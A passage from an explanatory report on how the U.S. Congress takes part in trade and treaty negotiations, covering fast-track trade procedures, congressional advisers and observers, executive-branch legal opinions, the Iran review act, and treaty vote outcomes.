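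Other objectives cover what negotiators should leave out of agreements. In amendments passed soon afterwards, Congress added that trade agreements should not require changes to immigration law or create new American obligations on climate change beyond those needed for the law's other objectives. The Senate Finance Committee also added a rule that an agreement could not use the fast procedure if it included a country in the worst category of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking. Congress later let the president waive this rule for a country that had taken concrete steps to improve.

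During the talks, any member of Congress can ask to see the relevant documents, including classified drafts. Staff with security clearances have access too. The U.S. Code also requires the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, which leads the negotiations, to meet any member who asks to discuss the goals, the state of the talks or likely changes in American law. By contrast, senators in the 1980s had to fight for the record of the INF negotiations, and they got it only after the treaty was finished.

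Some members take part more formally, as designated congressional advisers. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate can name any member of their chamber to this role after consulting the leaders of the committees concerned. The trade representative must accredit these advisers as delegates to negotiating sessions and consult them immediately before initialling an agreement. The 1962 law provided for five advisers and the 1974 law for ten, while the 2015 law sets no limit.

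The House and Senate each have an advisory group on negotiations as well. The core of each group is five members of the chamber's trade committee (Ways and Means in the House, Finance in the Senate), including the chairman and the senior member from the other party. Leaders of every other committee whose laws the agreement might affect also join or send someone in their place. All members are accredited to the delegation, and the chairmen and senior minority members of the two trade committees can each add up to three cleared staff, for a total of 12. The president must hold a meeting if a majority of either group asks for one.

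The groups receive briefings on a fixed timetable, more often as the talks near their end. They replaced a joint group created in 2002 that reportedly met infrequently. Unlike the Senate's arms control observers, they include House members and are chosen largely by committee membership, so the people who will later handle the bill are already involved.

After signing a trade agreement, the president sends Congress the final text, a draft implementing bill and an account of how the administration will carry out the agreement. The bill may contain only provisions that approve the agreement and this account or are "strictly necessary or appropriate" to implement the agreement. The law sets no deadline for submitting the bill, so presidents usually arrange the timing with congressional leaders.

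Once the president submits the bill, the committees have 45 session days to report it and cannot amend it. If they don't act, it goes to the floor anyway. Each chamber then debates it for up to 20 hours and decides by simple majority. Most trade agreements change tariffs, so the bill is usually a revenue measure, which the House has to vote on first.

The time limits matter most in the Senate, where the limit on debate prevents a filibuster and so lets a bill pass without 60 votes. The House usually takes up trade bills under special rules that forbid amendments anyway. The 2005 agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) passed the Senate by 55 votes to 45, and its opponents could have blocked it without the limit on debate. Of the free trade agreements in the Congressional Research Service's list of votes, it is the only one that received fewer than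 60 votes in a recorded Senate vote on final passage.

### Mock markups and ways to withdraw the promise

The House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees cannot amend an implementing bill after the president submits it, so they hold a "mock markup" of a draft beforehand. A markup is a meeting where a committee goes through a bill and votes on amendments. Each committee votes on changes to the draft, and the two may meet to reconcile their versions. None of this is in the statute, and the president can ignore the results, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the final bill often follows them.

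With CAFTA-DR, the Bush administration tried to accommodate many of the committees' suggestions. It also made concessions to sugar, textile and labour interests, and the bill passed the House 217 to 215. A year later, the Finance Committee unanimously supported an amendment to the bill for an agreement with Oman. The administration left the amendment out, arguing that it was not needed to carry out the agreement. Congress still passed the bill, but Fergusson reports that the episode led members of both parties to call for better consultation before signing.

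The foreign government has already signed the agreement by the time the committees hold a mock markup. The committees can change how American law will carry out the agreement, or prompt a side letter that clarifies a clause, but they rarely change the agreement itself. A member who objects to the text can best raise the objection in the advisory groups during the negotiations.

If Congress thinks the president has not kept to the bargain, it can withdraw the fast procedure in several ways:

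- Either chamber can refuse to extend the authority when the president asks for more time. The House and Senate both voted on this in 1991, and both allowed the extension.
- The two chambers can withdraw the procedure from a particular agreement if each adopts a resolution within 60 days of the other. The grounds are poor consultation or too little progress towards the objectives.
- Since 2015, one chamber acting alone can withdraw it for its own proceedings if the administration has failed to notify or consult Congress. In the Senate, opponents of the resolution can filibuster, so it would probably need 60 votes.
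- Either chamber can change its own rules at any time, for any reason.

The first two depend heavily on the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees, because a resolution cannot reach the floor unless those committees report it. The last does not, and it is the one the House used against a trade agreement with Colombia.

### Colombia, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the USMCA

The George W. Bush administration signed the Colombia agreement in November 2006. Democrats took control of Congress two months later, and many were unhappy with the labour provisions in the 2002 law and in agreements based on it. In May 2007 congressional leaders and the administration agreed on stronger labour and environmental terms for pending agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Congress approved the revised Peru agreement by wide margins that autumn.

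Bush submitted the Colombia bill in April 2008 without the consent of the House leadership. On 10 April the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadlines for it. The ban on amendments still applied, but the House no longer had to vote on the bill, and it didn't. President Obama submitted a new bill in 2011. The House passed it in October by 262 votes to 167 and the Senate by 66 to 33, almost five years after the agreement was signed. Colombia had negotiated on the understanding that Congress would decide promptly, but a simple majority of one chamber could remove the deadlines in a day.

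The Trans-Pacific Partnership, an agreement among the United States and 11 other countries around the Pacific, never reached a vote in Congress. Negotiations were well under way when Congress passed the 2015 law, partly with this agreement in mind. The countries signed in February 2016, about seven months after the law took effect, so the law's objectives came too late to shape much of the talks. The fast procedure starts only when the president submits a bill, and Obama never submitted one. The agreement was unpopular in an election year, and the main presidential candidates of both parties opposed it. In January 2017 the Trump administration told the other governments that the United States would not join. Those governments went ahead with a slightly modified version.

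The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) says that Congress has eventually approved every agreement submitted under these laws. That record is less impressive than it sounds because presidents can hold back agreements they expect to be rejected, as Clinton did with the Kyoto Protocol. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States never joined, therefore does not count as a defeat.

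The administration met every deadline up to the signing of the USMCA. Democrats won the House in November 2018, shortly before the three governments signed. During 2019 House Democrats still pressed for changes, mainly on labour, the environment, medicines and dispute settlement, and the three governments reopened the text. The House then approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41, and the Senate by 89 to 10. NAFTA had passed the House in 1993 by only 234 to 200.

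The revisions very probably won many of the Democratic votes. Other factors also helped, including President Trump's threats to leave NAFTA, which made it riskier to reject the replacement. But Mexico and Canada had to negotiate again after signing, which the ban on amendments was supposed to prevent. The usual checks also worked badly for the revised text, since Congress did not receive it before the implementing bill was introduced and the committees held no mock markup.

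The administrations that negotiated the Colombia trade agreement and the USMCA did so while their own party controlled the House, but then had to satisfy a new Democratic majority to win approval. Consulting the committees' senior Democrats during the talks might have revealed what a Democratic House would want. But an administration has less reason to make concessions to a minority whose votes it does not yet need.

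### Do the objectives and consultations have any force?

Critics say there are too many negotiating objectives and that they are too vague to bind anyone. The currency objective, for example, is vague enough that an agreement with a few reporting duties could count as progress. Congress alone judges whether an agreement has made enough progress, and a majority that likes the agreement has no reason to enforce the objectives strictly.

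But objectives that strictly bound negotiators might make agreements impossible, as Putnam warned. Loose wording lets negotiators give up some goals to achieve others. The objectives still influence the texts. Fergusson notes that trade agreements closely follow the structure of the objectives, and that disputes over an objective tend to return when an agreement uses the same language. The 2002 law did not require enforceable minimum labour standards, and many Democrats opposed both that law and the agreements based on it. In 2015 Congress wrote the 2007 compromise on labour and the environment into the objectives and called for those standards to be subject to the same dispute procedures as the rest of an agreement.

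The objectives are therefore useful mainly as an early statement of what will cause trouble later, and only if Congress settles them before the talks are far advanced. Some have argued that presidents should wait to request the authority until a nearly finished agreement gives members a reason to act. That may make the law easier to pass, but it leaves Congress little chance to influence the negotiation.

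Better evidence supports the complaint that consultation can become a formality. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, interviewed current and former congressional staff and officials about the talks held from 2002 to 2007. According to Fergusson's summary of its findings, the trade representative's office consulted Congress extensively and gave it good information. But many staff said that the meetings often felt more like briefings than an exchange of views, left too little time to influence the talks, and did not always cover last-minute changes to the text.

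The 2015 law addressed several of these complaints. It gave the advisory groups scheduled briefings, guaranteed them access to documents, and created the penalty that one chamber can impose alone. The USMCA is the only real test of whether these changes helped, and the results were mixed. On 31 August 2018, the administration gave Congress the required 90 days' notice that it would sign, when it had a preliminary agreement only with Mexico. Canada joined a month later, so the notice came before negotiators had finished the three-country text. Congress received the 2019 revisions even later, although House Democrats had demanded them.

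The vote without amendments is the most disputed part of the bargain. Modern trade agreements cover food safety, drug prices, data storage and many other matters that Congress usually regulates through ordinary laws. Critics argue that the bills implementing these agreements should go through ordinary debate and amendment, especially because writing current American policy into an agreement can make that policy harder to change.

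Supporters reply that Congress decides whether to grant the authority and can take it back. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Ways and Means and Finance committees have about as much control over trade agreements as over other bills in their field, but have to use it before the president submits the bill. That is a good answer for members of those committees, but other members have much less influence unless they are advisers. They can read the drafts and ask for meetings, but by the floor vote they can only accept or reject the whole agreement. The cases of 2007 and 2019 suggest that a determined House majority can still get the text changed by making clear that it will not pass the agreement as signed. This works better for party leaders than for an individual member with a narrower objection.

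A popular agreement may not need these procedures. The free trade agreement with Jordan passed both chambers by voice vote in 2001, while fast-track authority had lapsed. It covered only a small share of American trade, and few people objected to it.

### Trade agreements since the authority expired

The 2015 law has not applied to any new agreement signed since 1 July 2021, and President Biden never asked Congress for a replacement. *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026) reports that the authority was still lapsed in November 2026. LeClercq, a law professor who handled labour issues at the trade representative's office in the first Trump administration, thinks both administrations essentially ignored the law even while it was in force.

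Presidents have increasingly made narrower agreements that they don't submit to Congress. The Biden administration signed one with Japan in March 2023 on the minerals used in batteries and other technology, and the Trump administration concluded deals with Britain and the European Union in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) calls such agreements "hybrid" because it is unclear how much they rest on the president's own powers and how much on powers Congress has delegated. Some of the recent deals are not legally binding at all.

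In December 2022, members of the Senate Finance Committee objected that presidents interfered with Congress's constitutional authority if they used agreements it had not approved to bind the country on broad trade matters. Congress acted on a similar concern in 2023, when it passed a law approving an agreement the administration had signed with Taiwan that June. The law also set conditions for the agreement's entry into force and required consultation on later agreements with Taiwan. It gave members part of what trade promotion authority used to give them, but only for Taiwan and only after the first agreement had been signed.

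The lapse has exposed a limit of the 1974 bargain. The quick vote that Congress offers is valuable only to a president who needs a vote. An administration that wants to cut tariffs deeply or change other American laws still needs one. An administration that can achieve enough under existing laws, or through non-binding promises, has little reason to accept 90-day notices and congressional advisers. LeClercq argues that agreements made this way are worse as a result. She cites a 2025 trade agreement with Cambodia, which the Trump administration negotiated in months, as an example of a rushed deal with unrealistic commitments.

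Members have proposed several partial replacements. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) by Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, would let the president make a comprehensive trade agreement, but only with Britain. Another bill, described in a trade law firm's *legislative update*, covers digital trade agreements. It would require advance notice, consultation during the talks and a report before signing, and would then give Congress a fixed period to block the agreement. If Congress did nothing, the agreement would go ahead, which reverses the older arrangement.

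In July 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, introduced a broader bill to return power over trade to Congress. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *one pager on congressional trade powers reform act*, the bill would require Congress to approve tariffs the president proposes under several existing laws. It would also move the trade representative's office out of the Executive Office of the President and give it an inspector general.

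Congress has not moved consistently in this direction. In *Congress Takes Aim at Executive Tariff Power*, Lincicome (2026) saw growing interest among members in taking back some authority over trade, but not in wholesale reform. Two weeks later, in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, DeLuca (2026) reported that Congress had given the president more tariff powers in a bill on sanctions against Russia.

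Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. They soon began debating how to limit President Trump's tariffs. LeClercq thinks that in this debate they are neglecting Congress's other role, setting objectives for negotiations, and urges them to restore it even if that means restraining a future president of their own party.

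## How do members and staff join a delegation, and what can Congress insist on?

The trade laws give members of Congress an unusual right to join American delegations. In most other talks, members take part only if the president invites them or accepts the people their leaders have named. Presidents of both parties have denied that Congress can force them to do either, and no court has ruled on this. Congress has clearer authority to demand the text of an agreement, refuse money, or make a president wait before lifting sanctions that Congress imposed.

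### Negotiators, advisers, observers and visitors

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways for a member of Congress to take part in a negotiation. They differ mainly in who chooses the member and how close the member gets to the bargaining.

| Role | Who chooses the member | What the member can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | The president | The delegation's instructions and papers, and the bargaining itself |
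| Adviser | Usually the administration, by invitation; congressional leaders in trade talks | The delegation's own meetings and sometimes its sessions with the other side |
| Observer | Party leaders in Congress | Private briefings from the delegation and informal contact with the other side |
| Visitor | The member, or a committee or party leader who authorizes the trip | Whatever the embassy and the foreign government offer |

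Secrecy rules depend more on whether someone is a member of Congress or an aide than on their role in the delegation. Members need no security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified information, but the executive branch still decides which papers to show them. Staff need both a clearance and a reason to see the particular paper. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for anything they say in debate, although the Senate could punish a senator who revealed a negotiating position on the floor. The administration's practical remedy would be to share less with that senator afterward.

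Visitors have the least access but the most freedom. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence a dispute with the United States. Politicians often accuse one another of breaking it, but in 2001 the Congressional Research Service knew of only one indictment and no prosecutions. In 1975 the State Department considered the case of Senators John Sparkman and George McGovern, who had talked to Cuban officials, and concluded that nothing in the act appeared to stop members from holding such discussions as part of their legislative duties. McGovern had told the Cubans that he had come to listen and had no authority to negotiate.

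### The three senators of 1898

The most controversial role is negotiator. In 1898 President McKinley appointed five commissioners to make peace with Spain, three of them sitting senators. Cushman Davis of Minnesota, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and William Frye of Maine were Republicans. The third, George Gray of Delaware, was a Democrat who replaced a Supreme Court justice, according to *The Late War*, a report in the Feilding Star that September. The senators reportedly received only their expenses.

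In Paris the commissioners had to advise McKinley on whether to demand the Philippines. Davis and Frye signed a joint opinion, published by the Office of the Historian, in favour of taking all the islands. Gray opposed taking any of them. McKinley decided to demand them all, and on 10 December all five commissioners signed the treaty.

Eight weeks later the three senators voted on the treaty they had helped negotiate. The Senate approved it by 57 votes to 27, one vote more than it needed, according to Voteview's *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 349*, which lists Davis as the resolution's sponsor. Gray voted yes despite his objections in Paris. His Senate term ended in March, and McKinley made him a federal judge the same month.

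Gray's case shows why people objected. As a commissioner he had to follow the president's instructions, including one he thought wrong. As a senator he was supposed to judge the treaty independently, but voting against it would have meant repudiating his own signature. The judgeship made the conflict look worse, whether or not it was connected to his vote. George Frisbie Hoar, a Massachusetts Republican who opposed the treaty, took the Senate's complaint about such appointments to McKinley in person.

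Defenders of the practice say that members can insist on their independence while they serve on a delegation, and have both a right and a duty to judge the treaty freely when they return. In 1899, the treaty would still have passed if all three senators who had served on the delegation had abstained, because the count would have been 54 to 27, exactly two-thirds. It would have failed if two of them had voted no.

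Article I, Section 6 of the Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a civil office that was created, or whose pay was raised, during their current term, and bars anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress. Lawyers have disagreed about whether a place on a delegation is an "office" or too temporary to count. When President Madison chose Senator James Bayard and House Speaker Henry Clay to negotiate peace with Britain in 1814, both resigned from Congress first. Members no longer resign. Presidents appoint some of them each year to represent the United States at the United Nations General Assembly, and two senators signed the 1951 peace treaty with Japan. By the 1970s many observers considered the question settled.

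Naming members as advisers or observers avoids most of these difficulties, since they don't take the president's instructions or sign the result. But it also gives the president less assurance of their support, because an observer who dislikes the treaty can vote against it without embarrassment, as Malcolm Wallop did with the INF Treaty.

### Committee staff

Until the late 1940s Congress had few experts of its own to send to a negotiation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee relied on the State Department even to write speeches and committee reports, according to the committee's *Background Information on the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2000). A 1946 law provided for the first professional committee staffs.

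Congressional staff have since joined delegations as advisers and observers, often in technical talks. In 1991 and 1992, members and staff attended the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and its preparatory meetings. Staff advisers also went to a world conference on radio frequencies in 1992. Their attendance is much easier to document than what they did there. The State Department used to publish an annual list of congressional advisers, but it stopped after 1996 because the office that compiled the list lost its funding for the work.

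The fullest example is the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, or Helsinki Commission. Congress created it in 1976 to monitor the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding 1975 agreement on security and human rights in Europe. Eighteen of its 21 members come from Congress, and the law treats its employees as congressional staff. Some of these employees worked on the American delegation at the first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade in 1977, where they helped diplomats prepare proposals and raise human rights cases. The senators in Geneva, by contrast, mostly listened and asked questions.

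Staff can stay for weeks and read the drafts, while a senator may have only two days. But staff can't promise a vote, and a foreign delegation has less reason to care what they think.

### Can Congress require a seat?

The clearest dispute over who may join a delegation also involved the Helsinki Commission. In 1990 Congress passed a bill barring the State Department from spending certain funds on any delegation to the Helsinki talks that did not include the commission's representatives. President George H. W. Bush asked for advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions guide the executive branch.

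The office's reply, *Issues Raised by Foreign Relations Authorization Bill* (1990), called the requirement plainly unconstitutional for two reasons. The president alone represents the country abroad, so he alone chooses who speaks for it. He also controls what Congress learns about an ongoing negotiation, and a congressional representative in the delegation would give Congress regular access to secrets without his supervision. The opinion relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the president "alone negotiates".

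Bush signed the bill but said he would treat the requirement as advice he was free to reject. The commission's representatives continued to join delegations regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The executive branch takes the same view of laws that tell the president what to negotiate. The Congressional Research Service notes that one federal appeals court agreed, in a case about a law requiring the secretary of state to seek agreements to protect sea turtles. Congress has kept passing such laws. Some presidents have signed them without complaint, while others have said they would treat them as recommendations.

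OLC accepts the bargain behind trade promotion authority because a president can still negotiate without the promise of a fast vote. That is probably one reason presidents have tolerated so many congressional advisers in trade talks.

### The science office and China

In 2011 Congress tried to control whom American officials could talk to. A spending law enacted on 15 April barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NASA from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically allowed it.

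The ban conflicted with an existing agreement. Under a 1979 accord on scientific cooperation, the science office coordinated the American side of joint work with China, and its director, John Holdren, had signed an extension of the accord that January. Three weeks after the ban became law, Holdren met China's science minister for talks on innovation policy. He then spoke at a larger meeting led by the State and Treasury departments, and his office gave a dinner for the Chinese guests. The office put the total cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

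In September 2011, the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* sided with the science office. It argued that the president's power over diplomacy includes choosing his agents, receiving foreign officials, and doing the preparation that makes such meetings useful. Congress could refuse to fund many things, but it could not use a funding condition to control a power it could not control directly. Most or all of the office's meetings with Chinese officials could therefore go ahead.

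Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the office, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its own opinion. GAO reached the opposite conclusion in October. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explained GAO's reasoning to another House subcommittee. GAO found that the ban was clear and that the science office did not deny doing what it prohibited. GAO also found that the office had broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available, because it spent $3,500 on meetings with China when Congress had made no money available for them.

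GAO asked only whether the office had broken the law as written. It declined to judge whether the law was constitutional, which it considered a matter for the courts. The Justice Department did address that question, but it was advising its own side of the dispute. No court had reviewed the ban, and it was hard to see who could bring a case.

The president kept his legal position, but Congress had a stronger remedy in the budget. In July, before either opinion, the House Appropriations Committee had approved only $3 million for the science office, which had received $6.6 million the year before, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*. The final law gave the office $4.5 million, a cut of about $2 million after a week of meetings that had cost $3,500. Congress also repeated the ban in later years, with an exception for activities the agency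 certified in advance as safe.

### What *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* settled

The Supreme Court came closest to these questions in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). In 2002 Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama refused to apply it, because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court ruled six to three for the president. It held that he alone has the power to recognise foreign states and their governments, and that Congress cannot make him contradict his own decision in an official document.

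The Obama administration had asked for a broader ruling that the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations in general, citing the same passages of *Curtiss-Wright* that OLC had used in 1990. The Court declined. It pointed out that those passages had not been necessary to decide the earlier case, and said Congress also has a large role in foreign affairs.

In a case about passports, the Supreme Court remarked that the president has the sole power to negotiate treaties. The remark was not necessary to decide the case, so it does not settle whether Congress can require a seat on a delegation, but it does suggest how the justices would lean. A law forcing a president to include a particular senator would probably fail in court, if a case ever got there. Laws about reporting, money and sanctions are much safer, because they leave the president free to choose who negotiates.

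### Consultation, reports, money and nominations

Congress's earliest opportunity to be consulted comes from State Department rules known as the Circular 175 procedure, after the 1955 document that introduced them. Officials need approval from the secretary of state, or someone the secretary has authorized, before they negotiate or sign an agreement. The rules also call for them to consult congressional leaders and committees about plans for significant new agreements, including what form the agreements will take and what laws they will need. This consultation can happen before the talks begin, when advice is most useful. But the department decides which agreements are significant and how much consultation is appropriate, and Congress has no way to enforce the rules.

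The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 is binding but applies only after negotiations end. It requires the executive branch to send Congress the texts of international agreements that are not treaties, originally within 60 days after they took effect. Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2023 require a monthly report on what the government has signed or concluded, with the text of each and an explanation of its legal authority.

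The amendments also extended the act to some non-binding documents. The State Department has to report such a document if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chairman or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Documents that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The act makes it harder for a president to keep a deal from Congress, but a report on a signed text comes too late for Congress to change the text.

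Congress's control of funding can bring members into negotiations earlier. Since 1981 the law has required the administration to consult 16 named leaders of congressional committees and subcommittees before, during and at the end of talks on new American contributions to international development banks. The president cannot pay such a contribution until Congress appropriates the money, so negotiators have a practical reason to find out what Congress will accept.

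Nominations give the Senate limited control over negotiations. It can question an ambassador about a negotiation before confirming him, but presidents often send someone who needs no confirmation. Senators complained about this during the debate on an 1888 fisheries treaty with Britain. The treaty's supporters replied that since 1789, 438 people had negotiated for the United States without the Senate's approval and only 35 with it.

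Congress has since limited one version of the practice, in which the president gives an unconfirmed envoy the personal rank of ambassador. The rank can last no more than six months, and the president normally has to explain the appointment to the Foreign Relations Committee 30 days beforehand. The national security adviser, who sometimes negotiates for the president, does not need Senate confirmation.

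Congress can also pass a review law, which requires the president to submit an agreement and wait before carrying it out. Some of these laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and others require Congress to approve it. A waiting period works best when the president needs a power that Congress controls. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, without giving the 120 days' notice required by law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, the Justice Department had advised that the requirement was unconstitutional. Congress had more leverage over the agreement with Iran because it had imposed many of the sanctions that President Obama wanted to lift.

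### The Iran letter and the review act

In early 2015 the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not plan to ask Congress for a vote. The agreement would be a political commitment, and existing laws let him waive many American sanctions. In February Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress time to review any agreement first.

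On 9 March, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a senator for two months, had organised it. The letter warned that without Congress's approval, an agreement would be only a deal between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". It also wrongly described the Senate as ratifying treaties.

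Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that revoking the agreement would violate international law. American critics accused the senators of breaking the Logan Act, but nobody charged them. In 1978, Robert Byrd had helped make Carter's offer on oil prices credible to the West German chancellor. The 47 senators made Obama's promises less credible by telling Iran that he might not be able to keep them, which gave Iran a reason to demand more or offer less.

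Corker was one of seven Republican senators who did not sign Cotton's open letter to Iran's leaders. Obama had threatened to veto Corker's bill giving Congress a review of the nuclear agreement, so Corker needed enough Democrats to override him. In April 2015 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee shortened the basic review period from 60 days to 30 and dropped a requirement that the president certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. It then approved the bill unanimously, and Obama agreed to sign it. The Senate passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act on 7 May by 98 votes to 1, with the only vote against coming from Cotton, who wanted Obama to submit the agreement as a treaty. The House then passed it by 400 to 25.

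The act gave the president five days to send Congress the full text after reaching an agreement. During the review period, he could not waive the sanctions Congress had imposed, and Congress could approve the agreement, reject it or do nothing. If Congress rejected it, the president would lose the power to waive those sanctions.

But a resolution of rejection needed the president's signature, like any other law. If he vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. So 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could save this agreement by upholding the veto. With 41 senators, its supporters could filibuster the resolution and keep it from passing.

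The negotiators reached agreement on 14 July. Because Obama submitted it during the summer, the act gave Congress 60 days to review it instead of 30. On 10 September, the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution of rejection, two votes short of the 60 needed. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted in favour. Two more attempts to end debate failed. The House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the agreement, but that vote had no legal effect. The review period ended on 17 September, and the main sanctions relief began in January 2016.

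Senators who hoped to stop the agreement and senators who hoped to protect it could both vote for the review act, so its 98 votes were a poor measure of support for the agreement. The act gave senators the text, time for hearings and a chance to vote, but no part in the talks, which ended less than two months after Obama signed the act.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, as the 47 senators had warned a later president might. A Senate vote may not have saved it, since the following year Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously.

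## Did early involvement raise the odds of approval?

Early involvement may have helped in some close votes, but there is too little evidence to prove it. According to several accounts, the Arms Control Observer Group won votes for treaties. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, says the group helped the Reagan administration build support that eventually led to ratification. Nickolas Roth, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, believes the group played some part but finds its influence hard to demonstrate, because both parties regarded arms control as vital when the group was most active.

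### The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

In the late 1990s the Senate approved one treaty against weapons of mass destruction and rejected another. Both times, Bill Clinton was president, Trent Lott led a Republican majority of 54 or 55 senators, and Jesse Helms, who opposed both treaties, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. The Arms Control Observer Group followed the negotiations, which ended in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty a week before he left office. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996. But Bob Dole, by then the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Lott expressing doubts about the treaty. The Clinton administration expected to lose the vote and asked to postpone it.

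The administration then bargained with Republican senators, and they agreed on 28 conditions of consent. Clinton gave Lott a written assurance about the circumstances in which he would withdraw the United States from the treaty, and announced a reorganization of the foreign policy agencies that Helms had long wanted. Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. The treaty would have failed if eight of those 74 senators had voted no.

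Dole belonged to the observer group during the talks but still objected in 1996. He changed his mind after the Senate had won better terms and he had lost the election.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later, where Helms refused to move it forward. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and at the end of September 1999 Lott suddenly offered one within two weeks. Democrats accepted, then found that opponents already had more than the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. Many Republicans doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests, or keep its own warheads reliable without testing.

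According to Arms Control Today, Jon Kyl led the campaign against the treaty. He was then a co-chairman of the National Security Working Group, the observer group's successor. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51. Many considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency, as Bower notes in *An Invitation to Struggle* (2008). The Arms Control Association counted 17 Republicans who had joined a last-minute effort to postpone the vote. Even if all 17 had voted yes, the treaty would have had at most 65 votes, one short of two-thirds.

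Only four Republicans voted for the test ban, and none of them belonged to the working group that the U.S. Senate had announced that April. The group's ten Republicans included Richard Lugar, Ted Stevens and John Warner, who had all belonged to the earlier observer group and voted for START in 1992. Years of briefings had not made them dependable supporters of arms control, though they may simply have thought the test ban was a worse treaty than START.

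### The cases compared

The table gives Senate votes and the president's party at the time of the vote, or at the signing if there was no vote.

| Agreement | Early involvement | President's party | Senate majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles treaty, 1920 | None | Democratic | Republican | Rejected, 49–35 |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Members on the delegation | Democratic | Democratic | Approved, 89–2 |
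| SALT II, 1979 | Advisers with a loose role | Democratic | Democratic | No vote |
| Tokyo Round trade law, 1979 | Consultation under the 1974 trade law | Democratic | Democratic | Approved, 90–4 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Observer group | Republican | Democratic | Approved, 93–5 |
| START, 1992 | Observer group | Republican | Democratic | Approved, 93–6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Observer group | Democratic (signed by a Republican) | Republican | Approved, 74–26 |
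| NATO enlargement, 1998 | Observer group | Democratic | Republican | Approved, 80–19 |
| Kyoto Protocol, signed 1998 | Observer group and a resolution setting terms | Democratic | Republican | Never submitted |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | Observer group existed, but its part in the talks is unclear | Democratic | Republican | Rejected, 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | Briefings through the working group | Democratic | Democratic | Approved, 71–26 |
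| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Review law, but no part in the talks | Democratic | Republican | Took effect after opponents failed to end debate, 58–42 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed 2016 | Consultation under the trade laws | Democratic | Republican | Never submitted |
| USMCA, 2020 | Consultation under the 2015 trade law | Republican | Republican | Approved, 89–10 |
| Finland and Sweden in NATO, 2022 | Observer group | Democratic | Democratic | Approved, 95–1 |

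Members of Congress clearly had some formal role in the talks on 12 of these 15 agreements. Congress approved nine of the 12 and never voted on the other three. This doesn't show that early involvement raised the odds of approval, because the Senate approves the great majority of treaties anyway, and presidents can hold back those they expect it to reject.

Comparing arms control agreements signed before and after the observer group was formed gives a rough idea of what happens without one. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major agreements since 1945. Presidents signed eight before the group existed. Congress approved five of the eight within two years, by votes such as 80 to 19 for the partial test ban of 1963 and 88 to 2 for the ABM Treaty. The Senate did not approve the two test treaties of the 1970s until 1990, and it never voted on SALT II. Presidents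 signed the other seven agreements after 1985. The Senate approved six and rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999.

If late approvals count, the Senate approved seven of the eight earlier agreements and six of the seven later ones, so the observer group made no visible difference. If the two test treaties count as failures because they stalled so long, the earlier figure drops to five of eight, but the case for the group then depends on two treaties that presidents had not pushed very hard.

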